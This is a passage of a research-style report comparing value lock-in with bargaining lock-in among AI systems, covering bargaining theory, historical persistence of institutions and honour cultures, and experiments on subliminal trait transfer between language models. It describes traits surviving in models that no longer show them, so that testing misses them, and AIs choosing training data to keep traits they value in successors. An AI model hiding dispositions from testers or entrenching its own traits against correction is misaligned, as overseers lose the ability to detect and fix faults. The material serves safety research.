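Developers could also avoid a conflict between their AI systems by building only one system together. Torges describes arrangements ranging from a joint engineering project to a full merger. If every relevant developer took part, there would be no separate AI systems that needed to bargain with each other directly, and the developers would find it harder to back out than if they had only agreed to make separate systems compatible.

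The developers would still have to bargain over the joint system's design. Suppose two companies want it to follow different ethical principles and agree to give each set equal weight. If the system later became the basis of a dominant institution, their compromise could determine the values that govern everybody. Bargaining could lead to value lock-in this way, but only if the joint system gained that much power and nobody changed its goals first.

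Torges sees an advantage in developers not knowing which deal would favour them, but this ignorance could also lead them to accept a deal that is worse for everyone than some alternative. He notes that such a deal could leave a significant fraction of the resources in space unused, which would be a tragedy on some moral views.

He also gives reasons to doubt that developers would choose a joint system. Two teams would have to set up a shared administration, which could be expensive. If they only agreed to make their systems compatible, the agreement would need little enforcement, because neither side would gain by breaking it.

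Torges knows of no real case in which separate actors merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem. Countries have carried out joint projects for other reasons. The United Kingdom joined the American atomic bomb project because it could not build a bomb alone in the short term, and European countries founded the physics laboratory CERN because none of them could afford its facilities alone. Torges is more optimistic about a small group of private developers who understand and care about the stakes than about competing national projects.

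### Fixed values and lasting disputes

Value lock-in could happen in several powers at once if none of them can conquer the others. Suppose one power wants to fill the nearby star systems with temples to its god, its neighbour wants temples to a different god, and AGI-based institutions ensure that neither will ever change its mind. Their dispute may be permanent, but it won't necessarily lead to war.

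The reason comes from *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995), which shows that, under very broad conditions, rational states have some settlement available that they would all prefer to a risky and costly fight. In the dispute between North and South, these settlements were the splits that gave North between 40 and 80 units of land. More generally, suppose two powers dispute a prize worth 1. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the first *c*₁ and the second *c*₂. If both care only about their average gains, both would rather accept any settlement that gives the first a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂ than fight.

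The width of this range is *c*₁ + *c*₂, the total cost of war, no matter how differently the powers would use the prize. The powers with different gods could therefore divide the star systems and both do better than by fighting. The exception is extreme spite. If each power counts the other's losses fully as its own gains, no settlement is better for both than war.

Bargaining is harder when the powers cannot divide the prize, but Powell (2006) shows that a bargaining range still exists. If both powers want the same sacred planet, they could hold a lottery for it. The lottery would work like the simulated war between North and South, and it too would require the loser to honour the result.

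In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses Fearon's approach to study AIs and humans whose goals conflict. He stresses that most conflicts do not end in war, but thinks conflicts between AIs and humans would be unusually dangerous. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. They may also find it hard to limit a war once it starts, because human states can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but AI systems may have neither.

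Locked-in values could make disagreements about who would win a war more dangerous, because the winner expects to keep the prize for so long. In the dispute between North and South, a peaceful deal is ruled out only if each side overestimates its own chances and their estimates of North's chance of winning differ by more than 40 percentage points. If permanent possession raised the land's value from 100 to 10,000 but war still cost each side 20, a difference of more than 0.4 percentage points would rule out a deal. This effect would disappear if the cost of war rose in proportion to the land's value.

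Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power can also make bargaining break down, because a rising power cannot credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger. Suppose the land produces 100 units per decade, and South knows that North's chance of winning a war will rise from 60 to 90 per cent after the first decade. In a war, each side would lose 20 units, and the winner would own the land from then on.

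If South cares only about the next two decades, fighting now is worth 60 to it. North could offer South all the land's output for the first decade, which is worth 100, and South would accept. If South cares about ten decades, fighting now is worth 380. The same offer is worth only about 170, with 100 from the first decade and 70 that South could expect from a war afterwards. South therefore attacks, although both sides would do better if North could bind itself to share the land fairly for all ten decades. A power that expects to hold the same values forever has more reason to fear a future decline and more to gain from a binding treaty.

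Armed peace may also become more expensive than war. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists the costs of peace as one of four reasons rational states might fight. If North and South each had to spend 5 units per decade on weapons, a ten-decade standoff would cost them 100 in total. A war that cost them 40 in total would be cheaper if the winner could then disarm, so no division of the land would make both prefer armed peace. Over three decades, the weapons would cost only 30, and a peaceful settlement would remain possible. Verified disarmament could remove this motive for war, but only if neither side could secretly rearm.

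So fixed values can lead to war only if some lasting obstacle prevents agreement. But permanent disputes could be harmful even without a war. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. The threat works because they value different things, and Alice may not mind carrying it out.

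Forethought worries that even a small number of executed threats could destroy most of the future's value. If a unit of resources can do 50 times as much harm as good, then using 2 per cent of all resources to carry out threats would more than cancel the good done with the other 98 per cent. Forethought acknowledges that it hasn't studied threats in depth, and that little has been written publicly about them, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. It also doubts that every power would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable if they did.

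### Dominance and distant civilisations

A dominant institution would have no rivals on Earth to bargain with or race against, so value lock-in could prevent later bargaining failures.

But an attempt to become dominant could cause a war before it succeeded. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming military advantage over China, China might have an incentive to stop it by force while it still could. The same would be true if China were ahead. A state that expected its rival to lock in hostile values after winning would have even more reason to act early. Dominance would therefore help peace only if some power achieved it without provoking such an attack, or if the other powers agreed to a world government.

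Even a dominant institution might eventually have to bargain with a distant civilisation. By then it might have gone hundreds of millions of years without an equal, and so without small disputes that could reveal faults in its bargaining policy. If it had also halted philosophical inquiry to protect its founders' values, it might still be using their ideas about fairness and threats. Value lock-in would then have preserved an untested bargaining policy until the institution first needed it.

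One civilisation might also be so much stronger than the other that they would have little to bargain over. Goldstein notes that strategic models of conflict do not apply to humans stepping on anthills, because the losses from conflict become very small as the difference in power grows. If the two were more equal, they would have the same reasons as states on Earth to avoid a destructive war, and the same problems in reaching an agreement.

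Torges notes that even a single joint AI system could engage in acausal bargaining, in which agents that cannot communicate reach an implicit agreement by reasoning about what the others would do. A dominant institution that bargained this way could make commitments to civilisations it would never meet.

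## What does human history show about lasting values and lasting conflict?

Written history covers about five thousand years, so it can show what people have preserved for centuries, and how, but not whether values or institutions could last for millions of years. The claim about bargaining lock-in can be true even if faults don't last nearly that long. For example, a habit of meeting insults with violence that lasts two hundred years has persisted through many chances to correct it.

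### Religions and legal texts

Some texts have kept their authority far longer than most governments. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) notes that the highest law in Saudi Arabia is the Quran, which is about 1,400 years old. The royal decrees that set out the kingdom's system of government date only from 1992.

According to the Forethought paper, people who could write, such as the Bible's writers, influence today's world more than those who lived before writing. But a text can survive while its readers' values change. The medieval Church read the Bible as forbidding Christians to lend money at interest, but few churches now object to charging interest. In the nineteenth century, American slaveholders and abolitionists both quoted the Bible to defend their positions.

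MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) uses ancient China as an example of value lock-in. For several centuries Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for influence over China's warring states. In 221 BC the state of Qin finished conquering the others. It made Legalism its official doctrine and suppressed the rival schools, but fell within about fifteen years. The Han dynasty that followed came to favour Confucianism, and later dynasties examined candidates for government posts on Confucian texts until 1905.

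The Qin rulers' attempt to make their country's values permanent was the most determined and the quickest to fail. Confucianism outlasted many dynasties, probably because each new one needed trained officials and the training was Confucian. It also changed a good deal, partly by absorbing Buddhist ideas. The case is good evidence of path dependence, since the outcome of one early contest influenced Chinese government for two thousand years, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can preserve a particular set of values unchanged.

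MacAskill also discusses the abolition of slavery. Most large societies had accepted slavery for thousands of years, yet nearly all governments outlawed it within about two centuries. He argues that abolition was not inevitable and depended heavily on campaigners. If he is right, even very old values can collapse, and which values replace them is partly a matter of chance. This supports the premise that future values are still open but counts against treating a value's age as a sign of permanence.

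Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember Confucianism because it lasted, while Mohism, once one of its main rivals, faded within a few centuries. To estimate how often attempts to make values last succeed, one needs a list that includes the failures.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compiled a list of the 792 constitutional systems that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006. They count a constitution as dead when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment rules. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force.

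The mean lifespan of a constitution was 17 years. According to Elkins and colleagues, about 7 per cent of constitutions last less than two years, half have ended by 18 years, and only 19 per cent reach 50. Lifespans average 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. They also seem to be getting shorter, falling from an average of 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since then. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones later counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, with a mean lifespan of 43 years. Even in the most stable regions, constitutions have typically lasted for decades rather than centuries.

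Elkins and his co-authors blame ambitious leaders, who often act during a war or another crisis. A leader whose plans conflict with the constitution can amend it, get a court to reinterpret it, or throw it out. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it.

Such leaders have less reason to replace a constitution that is easy to amend. A constitution that is much easier to amend than average has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the age of 50, compared with 13 per cent for one that is much harder to amend. Ginsburg and Melton also attribute the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution to ease of amendment. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), they found that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached the age of 100. That figure overstates how fragile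 constitutions are, because many of the 900 had been enacted less than 100 years earlier.

The constitutions that last tend to be those that allow change, so a constitution's age is poor evidence that its original values are still in force, and its early replacement is equally poor evidence that values have changed. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards, yet Elkins and his co-authors describe its regime as consistently authoritarian. Chile, by contrast, kept General Pinochet's 1980 constitution, with significant amendments, after it became a democracy. New constitutions also tend to resemble the ones they replace. Across 92 features of the texts, the correlation between a new constitution and its predecessor is 0.53, compared with 0.98 for a constitution before and after a year of amendments.

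The same data bear on MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity", in which each period of stability helps a regime to secure a longer one. If constitutions faced the same risk of ending every year and half of them ended by age 18, about 15 per cent would reach 50. The estimated share is 19 per cent, which suggests that the risk falls somewhat with age. Elkins and his co-authors also find an overall decline, despite peaks at around ages 10 and 35. However, the weakest constitutions end first, so the average risk would fall with age even if no individual constitution became more secure. Too few last past 50 to show whether the risk keeps falling. Even a very old constitution can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

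These constitutions also had no outside enforcer. When a leader breaks the rules, citizens or elites have to resist together, and each person is better off keeping quiet unless enough others join. An AI system that reliably enforced a constitution would remove this problem, so history is a better guide to human institutions than to AGI-based ones.

### Cultures of honour

Dispositions towards conflict can also last a long time and then change quickly. The Forethought paper mentions that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated. Japan could do without them as long as it had no dangerous rivals, but after an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government wanted firearms again, presumably because it feared a war with better-armed foreigners.

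The best-studied example of a lasting disposition towards conflict is the culture of honour, in which men answer insults and threats with violence to protect their reputation. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in 1996 that the white American South inherited this culture from Scottish and Scots-Irish herders who settled there in the eighteenth century. Thieves can take a herder's whole livelihood in one night, so herders cultivate a tough image to deter them, as Nisbett explains in The University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*. In bargaining terms, this is a commitment to retaliate, which makes sense where no police or courts will help.

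Nisbett, Cohen and two colleagues tested the idea on male students at the University of Michigan. An accomplice bumped into a student in a corridor and swore at him. After the insult, levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79 per cent in southerners and 33 per cent in northerners. In another experiment, a very large man walked towards the student down a corridor with room for only one of them to pass. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, while those who had just been insulted waited until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to when northerners stepped aside.

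The experiments suggest that a readiness to fight can survive among people who have never owned a herd. But southerners who go to university in Michigan may not be typical of the South, and the experiments cannot show whether the difference came from herding or from other causes, such as slavery or poverty.

### Homicide and Scots-Irish settlement

*A History of Violence* (Grosjean, 2012) tests the historical explanation by comparing where settlers from Scotland and Ireland lived in 1790 with where homicides happened between 2000 and 2007. Grosjean could match settlers' origins in the 1790 census to modern crime data for 150 counties. The Deep South had 8.59 homicides per 100,000 people, nearly three times the rate in northern states.

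In the Deep South, counties with a larger share of these settlers in 1790 have more homicides today, especially by white offenders. Grosjean finds no such link for homicides by black offenders. The additional killings are mostly between acquaintances, and robbery is not systematically more common in these counties, which also fits a concern with reputation. In the North, the settlers' share makes little difference.

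She thinks the culture survived where the law was weak. She measures early institutions by combining each county's tax revenue per person in 1870 with its number of newspapers per person in 1840. In counties that scored well, the link between settlers and modern homicide disappears. Her explanation is that parents teach their children to fight for their reputation where doing so benefits them, and stop where courts and sheriffs protect them. The link was stronger in the early twentieth century and has weakened steadily since the early 1980s. Her published article, *A History of Violence* (2014), reports the same link between weak institutions and the survival of the culture.

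If she is right, a disposition towards conflict can last for two centuries, but it depends on conditions that people can change. Other research she cites supports this. Fisman and Miguel studied parking violations by United Nations diplomats and found that a diplomat's home culture stopped mattering once enforcement began. Voigtländer and Voth found that anti-Semitic attitudes had persisted in Germany since the Middle Ages but had disappeared in the most active trading regions, where discriminating against outsiders was expensive.

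There is reason for caution about some of Grosjean's numbers. In the 2012 version, a one standard deviation increase in the settlers' share is associated with a 7.7 standard deviation increase in the Deep South's homicide rate, an effect so large that it is hard to attribute to any single historical cause. Her Deep South counties also come from only two states, Virginia and South Carolina. Earlier attempts to confirm Nisbett and Cohen's theory had mixed results, and Chu, Rivera and Loftin questioned whether herding and homicide were linked at all.

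### The statistical case against persistence studies

A more general criticism of such research, which economists call persistence studies, is that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. If ten adjoining counties share both a settlement history and a high homicide rate, they may be closer to one piece of evidence than ten, and a test that counts them as ten will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

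Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulate 250 imaginary towns to show how a test can find a link between past and present where none exists. Each town gets a "historical" number and a "modern" number. Nearby towns get similar numbers, but the historical and modern numbers are unrelated. A sound test would find a statistically significant link in about 5 per cent of simulations. A common test that ignores the similarity between neighbours finds such a link in 38 per cent.

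Kelly's *The standard errors of persistence* (2019) examined 27 studies from leading journals. In most of them, random numbers with a similar geographical pattern could replace the historical explanation, and they often fit the data better. A later version of this work, *Understanding Persistence*, applied simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

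The 2024 paper retests 30 studies with a more elaborate method. Most had originally reported a *p*-value (the probability of seeing so strong a link if there were no real effect) of around 0.001 or less. With the new method, only two of the 30 results are significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent. One of the 30 is a famous study by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, which traces the quality of modern institutions to how many European settlers died in each colony. Controlling only for world region and distance from the equator raises its *p*-value from below 0.001 to 0.25. The criticism therefore weakens the evidence for lasting institutions as well as for lasting violence.

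Conley and Kelly retested one leading result from each study and do not claim to have disproved any of them. An effect may exist even if a test cannot distinguish it from chance. Defenders of persistence research could also argue that culture spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so a method that removes broad geographical patterns may also remove part of a real effect.

Grosjean's study is not among the 30, but it uses the same kind of data. Her result holds when she compares only counties within the same state, and she finds no similar link between homicide in the South and settlers from England, Wales, France, Germany or Holland. These checks make an accident of geography less likely, but they don't show how often random numbers with the same geographical pattern would produce an equally strong result. Her finding is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed.

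### Bargaining in different societies

Bargaining experiments bear more directly on the bargaining claim. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Henrich et al. (2005) ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies. Torges reports that the mean offer ranged from 25 to 57 per cent of the money across these societies, compared with 42 to 48 per cent among Western university students.

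Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) pooled results from many ultimatum-game experiments in a meta-analysis. Proposers offered about 40 per cent on average, and responders rejected about 16 per cent of offers. They found systematic regional differences in responders' behaviour but not in proposers' offers. The lack of regional differences in offers seems to conflict with the wide range of offers in the fifteen societies. The likely reason is that most of the pooled experiments used students, whose lives are more alike than those of whale hunters and forest farmers.

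Such differences could matter when people from different societies meet. Suppose people in one society accept any offer above 20 per cent, while people in another reject anything below 40. If a proposer from the first society offers 30 per cent to someone from the second, the offer will be rejected and both will get nothing, although it would have been accepted at home. Torges cites a review by Matsumoto and Hwang (2011), in which most studies found less cooperation and more competition between people of different cultures than within one culture. He considers this weak evidence for incompatible standards, because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

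These experiments show that bargaining behaviour varies, but not that it lasts, because each measured a society at about one point in time. A society that offers 25 per cent today might have offered 40 per cent two generations ago. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the game in the same places over several decades, or follow migrants and their children. Henrich and his co-authors found higher offers in societies where people traded more in markets and cooperated more in their daily work. If those conditions cause the higher offers, bargaining behaviour may change when people change how they make a living.

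Results from the ultimatum game suggest that separately trained AI systems could learn incompatible standards, as people with different upbringings seem to, but they offer almost no evidence that such standards become impossible to correct.

### From people to AI systems

People pass on values imperfectly through teaching and institutions. About eight generations separate the settlers of 1790 from Americans in 2000. If all the settlers had shared a trait, each generation had passed it on 90 per cent of the time, and nobody had picked it up any other way, about 43 per cent of their descendants would still have had it in 2000. Copying an AI system exactly involves no such loss, so every copy will bargain as the first one did.

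But developers may replace an AI system within months. If they replaced it every six months, eight generations would pass in four years. A bargaining fault could still carry over, for example if the new system learned from the old one's behaviour or trained in the same faulty environment. Otherwise, each replacement would give developers a chance to remove it. A culture has no designer who can replace every member at once, so in this respect human history may make bargaining faults look harder to correct than they would be in AI systems.

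Another drawback of exact copying is that a population of identical AI systems has no dissenting minority. An honour culture includes people who dislike fighting, and their children and neighbours can learn from them. But exact copying also has an advantage, because developers who find a fault in one copy know that all the others have it too.

Grosjean's explanation also suggests why replacing AI systems might not be enough. On her account, violence persisted because nobody else protected people's property, and tradition alone could not sustain the violence where the law was strong. Powerful AI systems with no authority above them could be in the same position as the herders. If their rivalry rewards quick retaliation, a developer might retire one aggressive system and train another like it.

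## What do experiments on AI systems show?

If a developer replaces an aggressive AI system, the new one may be aggressive too, because developers increasingly train models on text that older models wrote. Experiments on whether models pick up traits this way have mostly used harmless preferences, such as a liking for cats. They are therefore closer to evidence about values than about bargaining, though spite might pass on in a similar way.

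### Do dispositions pass from one model to the next?

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student's training data did not include the instruction, but the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

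Cloud and colleagues explained this by noting that teacher and student begin as copies of the same base model, with identical weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A teacher that has learned to prefer cats outputs slightly different numbers from one that has not. As the student learns to imitate those outputs, its weights move in a similar direction to the teacher's, and its preference for cats grows too.

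If this happens only between models that share a base, a fault could spread through one developer's products without reaching a rival's. Later studies disagree about whether a shared base is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a small effect with far more data. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Llama model named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen model trained on the same sequences named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers.

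*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides the most systematic comparison. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97 per cent of students came to favour the target animal more than any student in a comparison group whose teachers had no such preference. Among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different initial weights and had seen their original training data in different orders, only 19 per cent of students passed the same test, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A trait can therefore pass through number sequences without a shared base model, but it usually passes much less well.

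Another training method transferred preferences more easily. The student wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied the probabilities it would have given to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass a preference for bears between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tried. The smallest model also passed it to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them. This matters because successors are often larger than the models they replace, and because developers increasingly use the method. The transfer was easier to explain than in the number experiments, though, because the teacher's probabilities covered words for animals, and leaving those words out reduced the transfer sharply.

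The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With one common training setting, the student mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when it received the same background instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent when the instructions were blank. The baseline was 9 per cent. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a small model when they trained all of its weights.

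*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method failed to transfer the claim that AI is superior to humans, and that even simple preferences transferred meaningfully in only one of four models. A bargaining policy such as "punish anyone who demands more than half" is more complicated than a preference for a favourite animal. Like the claim about AI superiority, it relates several things to each other, so it might fail to transfer for the same reason.

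Bargaining also takes skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that counted letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy. A student built on the same model improved at the task after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, though it remained far below the teacher. A student from another model family did not improve, scoring 9.5 per cent against 9.3 per cent for a comparison student. That student was able to learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 per cent.

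It is also unclear exactly what the student learns. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out, a student of an owl-loving teacher may have acquired a preference for owls, or may only think about owls more often. A model that often thinks about retaliation could be more likely to retaliate, or just quicker to warn people about it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop preferences that are similar but not identical to the teacher's. An imprecise copy of a fairness standard could itself cause problems if the old and new systems then disagreed about what was fair.

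### Ten generations of copies

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a trait lasts when it is passed from one model to the next. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, had it continue number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the results. Each copy then produced the numbers used to train the next fresh copy, for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the owl-trained models mentioned owls every time. The first-generation copies did so in 55.6 per cent of their answers and the tenth-generation copies in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

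After the first step, the share of answers mentioning owls fell by an average of about a tenth per generation. If it kept falling at that rate, which the experiment can't establish, fewer than 1 answer in 100 would mention owls by the thirty-ninth generation. With a new model every six months, that would take almost twenty years. That is far too short to count as value lock-in, but a bargaining fault could start a war in that time.

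These chains probably preserved the trait better than average. Vo and colleagues ran three, and chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their answers consisted only of numbers, which gave the students more to learn from. Every student also started from the same base model, whereas a real successor may have a new one. Vo and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Roe and co-authors, in which most of the seven traits also held steady or faded.

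A trait can remain inside a model that no longer shows it. Without their usual background instructions, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' did. When the researchers pushed the original model's activity in the direction they had measured in a tenth-generation student, the original model started mentioning owls. If a readiness to retaliate behaved like this, developers who tested a model only in ordinary conversations could miss it.

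Testing the older model might not reveal what its successor will inherit. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the teacher model learned its preference from documents about how much people love bears. Rewriting the statements of preference in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference for bears but weakened its students' preference. A developer would therefore need to examine how the older model acquired a trait as well as how strongly it expresses it.

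### Fast replacement

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the leading model on its capabilities index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Developers therefore get frequent chances to remove a fault in a model's values or bargaining.

But a new leader may inherit traits from the old one, especially if it comes from the same developer and learned partly from its predecessor's answers. The experiments with number sequences suggest that it will inherit little if it comes from another developer and has a different base model. The older model may also stay in use after it loses the lead. A system that runs a country's missile defences, for example, might be much harder to replace than a chatbot.

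*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares successive models in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families and finds that their measured values become more tightly clustered, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. This could be because later models inherit values from earlier ones, but developers may also have trained successive models towards similar goals. The training that turns a base model into an assistant also shifted its values, in different ways in different models. Later training can therefore change a model's values, but it may not remove every goal the model learned earlier.

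A single model can also keep a set of values fairly steady over repeated conversations. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulations in which language models played people with different values, based on an international survey. Even in the model with the most drift, only 6.4 per cent of these characters drifted by the stricter of two measures. However, the models were poor at preserving moderate positions. They were also playing assigned roles, so the results are weak evidence of what the models themselves would protect.

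### Do AI systems bargain in stable and incompatible ways?

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested bargaining directly by comparing how AI agents did against partners they had trained with and against partners from separate training runs. In the simplest bargaining game, two agents repeatedly choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing.

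In this game, Bach gives the larger total and Stravinsky gives the more equal split. If one agent always insists on the larger total and the other on the more equal split, both get nothing in every round. Tossing a coin to choose the concert would give them 3 and 1.5 points on average, which is best by a third standard, the Nash solution.

Separately trained agents usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a fairness standard, and much worse if they did not. Some agents had a standard built in. Others had no built-in standard and used LOLA, a learning method that takes account of how an opponent learns. In a game where two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones, separate LOLA training runs still settled on different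 concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. This supports Torges's worry that developers could create incompatible systems without intending to.

Some agents also mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating. In another game, two agents collected coins on a grid. Collecting certain coins together produced the most points overall but favoured one agent. A more equal standard allowed the other agent to sometimes take a coin for itself, but agents that maximised the total treated this as cheating and punished it. Kokotajlo's two AGIs make the same mistake because they define bullying differently, and they end up at war.

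Stastny and colleagues reduced the problem by giving agents a list of acceptable standards. If such an agent noticed that its partner was following another standard on the list, it picked a standard again at random instead of punishing the partner. In the concert game, two of these agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common. With two standards to choose from and an immediate new choice after each clash, they would clash once on average before agreeing.

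However, a flexible agent can be exploited. Suppose an agent that would accept either concert meets one that insists on Bach. Each round, the insistent agent gets 4 points and the flexible agent gets 1, when it could have had 2 from Stravinsky. The flexible agent still does better than by refusing, but its developer may regret making it flexible. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between cooperating reliably and avoiding exploitation. It gives developers a reason to build stubborn agents, much as in a commitment race.

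The experiments are good evidence that agents trained separately can learn incompatible bargaining policies, but not that these policies become permanent. The agents could not revise their standards because their designers had not given them a way to, and a fairly simple change helped. Real disputes could be harder in one respect, because the experiments assumed that each agent knew what the other wanted. Unlike these agents, language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness, which might give them more standards in common or more arguments for insisting on their own.

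### Tests of reasoning about safe Pareto improvements

Besides testing whether language models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to check whether models refuse an SPI because they misunderstand the other side's incentives, or treat disputed questions about SPIs as settled. It plans to start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents, and then to more realistic simulations.

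The agenda's evidence about current models is still anecdotal, and the Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining problems. Even a small fraction could be too many. If a model made a disastrous commitment in 2 per cent of serious disputes, and failures were independent, it would have about a 45 per cent chance of making at least one such commitment over 30 disputes.

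The Center also wants to see whether models do better after reading an explanation of SPIs. If they do, the problem would be mainly a lack of knowledge, which developers could easily supply before the models made any commitments. If they don't, the problem might lie in how the models reason about other agents and could be harder to correct.

### Can feedback between people and models entrench beliefs?

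Beliefs could also outlast a model because its users keep them and teach them to the next model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that chatbots learn opinions from people, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident in them. They study the beliefs and values of human populations, not how AI systems bargain.

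The danger comes from counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose Ana thinks a claim is 60 per cent likely to be true, and an AI with no evidence of its own learns her opinion. If she asks the AI and treats its answer as an independent opinion, she should become 69 per cent confident. If the AI then learns her new opinion and she combines its answer with her original evidence, she reaches 77 per cent, and then 84 per cent after another round, although neither of them has learned anything new about the claim.

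In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, an AI exchanges beliefs with *N* − 1 people, who also keep gathering their own evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 0.1 means treating a belief as a tenth as precise as its holder claims. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is no more than 1, everyone's beliefs eventually converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the AI and the people reinforce each other's errors, and nobody's beliefs converge on the truth, however much evidence people gather. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

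Even millions of users may not be enough to pass the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. A poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. The result also requires the double-counting to continue, but a developer who noticed it could give less weight to opinions that users had picked up from earlier models.

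Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from an online debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an authority, played by the same model, that had read all their opinions. On every topic, the group moved close to one extreme. On one topic, agents that started out evenly divided were almost unanimous after 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and people with other sources of information might be harder to persuade.

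Their real-world evidence comes from nearly 840,000 conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety on those subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers had data on three switches to a newer version, and the trend turned downwards at each one.

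Qiu and colleagues then checked whether the variety of ideas also fell among individual heavy users after updates, allowing for differences such as language and how long each person had used the service. All six measures suggested a drop, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops happened. People may also have raised a narrower range of ideas with the chatbot without changing their minds about anything.

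If the loop is real, replacing models quickly would not break it, because each new model would learn from users whom earlier models had influenced. The same process could affect bargaining. Suppose officials ask an AI whether a rival will back down, and their reports then help to train the next AI. A guess about the rival could become a shared conviction without any new evidence. Qiu and colleagues did not test beliefs about rivals, and a rival's actual behaviour might correct such beliefs.

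### Successors built by AI under competition

In the experiments on inheritance, people chose the base models and the training data. An AI that built its own successor could choose data that preserved a trait it valued, or remove a trait it recognised as a fault. It might also pass on a trait neither it nor its developer had noticed.

Real competition could also change the result. The owl preference faded by about a tenth per generation without selection for or against it. Rivalry between developers would offset that loss if it strengthened a disposition by a ninth each generation, so even a slight competitive advantage might preserve an aggressive bargaining style, while a slight disadvantage would make it fade faster. None of these experiments followed a disposition through successors built mostly by AI systems while real rivals competed with them.

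## Is bargaining lock-in more or less plausible than value lock-in?

Values count as locked in only if they last for millions of years, but a fault in a bargaining policy can do its damage within five years. The comparison therefore depends largely on how long the values and the policy each have to last.

### How long a feature has to last

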